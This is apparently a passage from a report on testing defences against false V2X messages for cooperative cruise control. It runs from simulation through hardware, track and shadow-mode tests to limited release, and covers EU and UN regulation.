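To simulate how vehicles send messages, testers need real recordings instead. They can copy the missing fields and the pattern of lost messages from these recordings into the simulation.

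Attackers who adapt look for whatever the defence misses. *Cooperative misbehavior detection algorithm* (Gambigliani Zoccoli, Trabucco and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack named SixPack. The attacker reports an emergency stop while driving on, then gradually moves the reported position back to the true one. Every message is plausible and consistent with the one before, so detectors that check only messages have difficulty catching it. Andrade Salazar and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness against an attacker who can change every field.

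Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues propose comparing the messages with images from cameras at junctions or on traffic lights. Weather then matters again, because fog affects a camera but not a check of the messages alone. The strongest defence against a clever attacker is therefore also the one that most needs testing in fog, heavy rain and darkness.

### Real hardware with simulated traffic

After pure simulation, the next step is usually to run the defence on real equipment. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish several versions. In software-in-the-loop testing, the real software runs in a simulated world. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, a physical control unit receives simulated inputs. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car drives on an empty track among virtual vehicles, so a virtual leading car can brake hard without endangering anyone.

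Hardware tests show whether the defence is fast enough. Zhang and colleagues' check takes 92 ms on a server processor with a powerful graphics card, just within the lidar's cycle of about 100 ms. A production control unit has much less computing power, and *System-Level Feasibility Constraints for In-Vehicle Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) argues that most detection research overlooks such limits. RECAP's controller has only 10 ms for each step.

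Running a detector on small boards is an inexpensive first step from simulation towards road tests. *Implementation of local misbehavior detection algorithm on embedded devices* (2025), by Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues, moves a detector from simulation to a Raspberry Pi 5, which handles the radio, and an NVIDIA Jetson, which processes real lidar data. The detector checks a message only if the claimed position lies within the lidar's view, and raises an alarm if the lidar finds nothing near that position. The group had to deal with problems that a simulator can hide, such as converting the lidar's coordinates to those in the messages.

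At this stage, the simulator normally supplies the weather and night-time conditions, so its errors carry over into the tests. A tester can weaken the signal between two real radios to imitate a blocked path, or put a real camera or lidar in a fog chamber.

### The closed track

Moving from simulation to a test track adds real tyres, brakes, radar and radio reception. Feng, Ukkusuri and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Resolution Simulation Platform for Transportation System Security Testing and Evaluation*, say that testing attacks in the real world is usually too risky. On a track, testers can reduce the danger by replacing the leading car with a soft target on a moving platform.

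One short track test would be especially informative for RACCON. A leading car would hold a constant speed while reporting an acceleration of +2 m/s². The CACC formula predicts that an undefended following car will settle about 0.32 m too close, but in Boddupalli and colleagues' simulation a smaller error in the reported acceleration caused a collision. The test would show which result is right, and so how much of RACCON's advantage is real.

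Testing at night is easy, since testers can wait until dark and switch the lamps on or off. Sprinklers can supply rain, and the Virginia Smart Roads test site has towers that make rain, snow and fog. Wet, polished surfaces give tyres roughly the grip of snow or ice all year round, but the cameras still record clear weather. To test poor grip, falling snow and spray together, most teams have to travel to a cold region in winter, which makes snow at night one of the most expensive conditions in the grid.

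Track tests are too few to estimate error rates, and the drivers know what is coming. IRT SystemX's *Demonstrate the resilience of mobility services on a real vehicle* (2025) reports on misbehaviour detection developed with Ampere, Renault's electric-car company. A demonstration of this kind shows that the parts work together in a car, but not how often they fail.

### Silent running on public roads

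In silent running, often called shadow mode, the defence runs in cars on the road and records what it would have done, but does not control the car. This is its first exposure to ordinary drivers, other manufacturers' equipment and worn sensors. The main result is a credible estimate of how many false alarms it raises per hour.

Test cars encounter bad weather and darkness only as often as they naturally occur, so collecting data on these conditions can be slow. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, snow makes up 2% of their driving, and 4% of the vehicles ahead are connected, as in China in 2025. The fleet then collects 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.8 hours of useful snow data a day. If a quarter of this is at night, that is 12 minutes of night-time snow data. Cars from the same maker, driven where snow is common, would collect it faster.

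These data will contain almost no real attacks, so the software can add a false value to a copy of a received message and check whether the defence detects it. Nobody transmits anything false, and the car never acts on the false value. But because the car doesn't react, silent running can't show whether RACCON's replacement acceleration would have kept a safe distance.

### Limited release

Only a limited release, in which the defence controls a small number of cars, tests how drivers respond to it on public roads. It can show, for instance, that other drivers cut into the larger gap a car leaves after a false alarm, or that the car's own driver brakes because its behaviour is unexpected. It also gives attackers a working product to study.

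The maker can begin with dry motorways by day, then add rain, darkness and snow one at a time, once silent running has produced enough data for each. Outside the permitted conditions, the car would use ordinary ACC.

Even this stage has statistical limits. If 500 cars each drive 300 hours in a year without a harmful failure, the true failure rate is very likely below one in 50,000 hours. At 60 km/h, the cars would cover 9 million km in total, but Lambertenghi and colleagues note that demonstrating a fatality rate comparable to human drivers' would take hundreds of millions. Simulation therefore remains part of the evidence after release, and some of the tests may need repeating after each software change.

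### What regulators ask of simulation

In the European Union, Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 on the approval of fully automated vehicles requires a manufacturer that relies on virtual tests to show that its simulation tools are credible. The manufacturer must document the tools, their assumptions, the origin of their data and the competence of the people who use them. It must also check the software for errors, compare the simulation's results with physical tests and estimate the remaining uncertainty.

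RACCON's published evidence is weak on the last two items. The comparison with real driving covers four vehicles from one of 24 conditions, and the following vehicle's calculated motion has not been confirmed with a physical car.

The regulation doesn't apply to RACCON, though, because cruise control leaves a human driver in charge. It would matter if a fully automated vehicle used V2X messages to drive and its maker offered simulated attacks as part of the safety evidence.

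The UN's rules are limited in a similar way. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways. UN negotiators have also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, with a vote planned for June 2026. It is meant for systems that do all the driving, so it too would apply to a message defence only as part of such a system.

UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, applies to ordinary cars in the countries that have adopted it, including the EU's members and Japan, but not in the United States. Manufacturers must assess the risks to a vehicle, take measures against them and test that the measures work. The regulation's list of threats includes false V2X messages. According to *Behavioral Residualization for Unsupervised Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN Networks*, Regulation 155 and the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 now treat intrusion detection as an essential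 complement to other protections.

Regulation 155 doesn't prescribe a learned defence, a detection rate or a set of weather conditions, and it has no equivalent of the EU's rules on the credibility of simulations. A manufacturer could therefore present simulated attack tests for a defence like RACCON, and the approval authority would have to judge whether a simulated snowy night resembles a real one.
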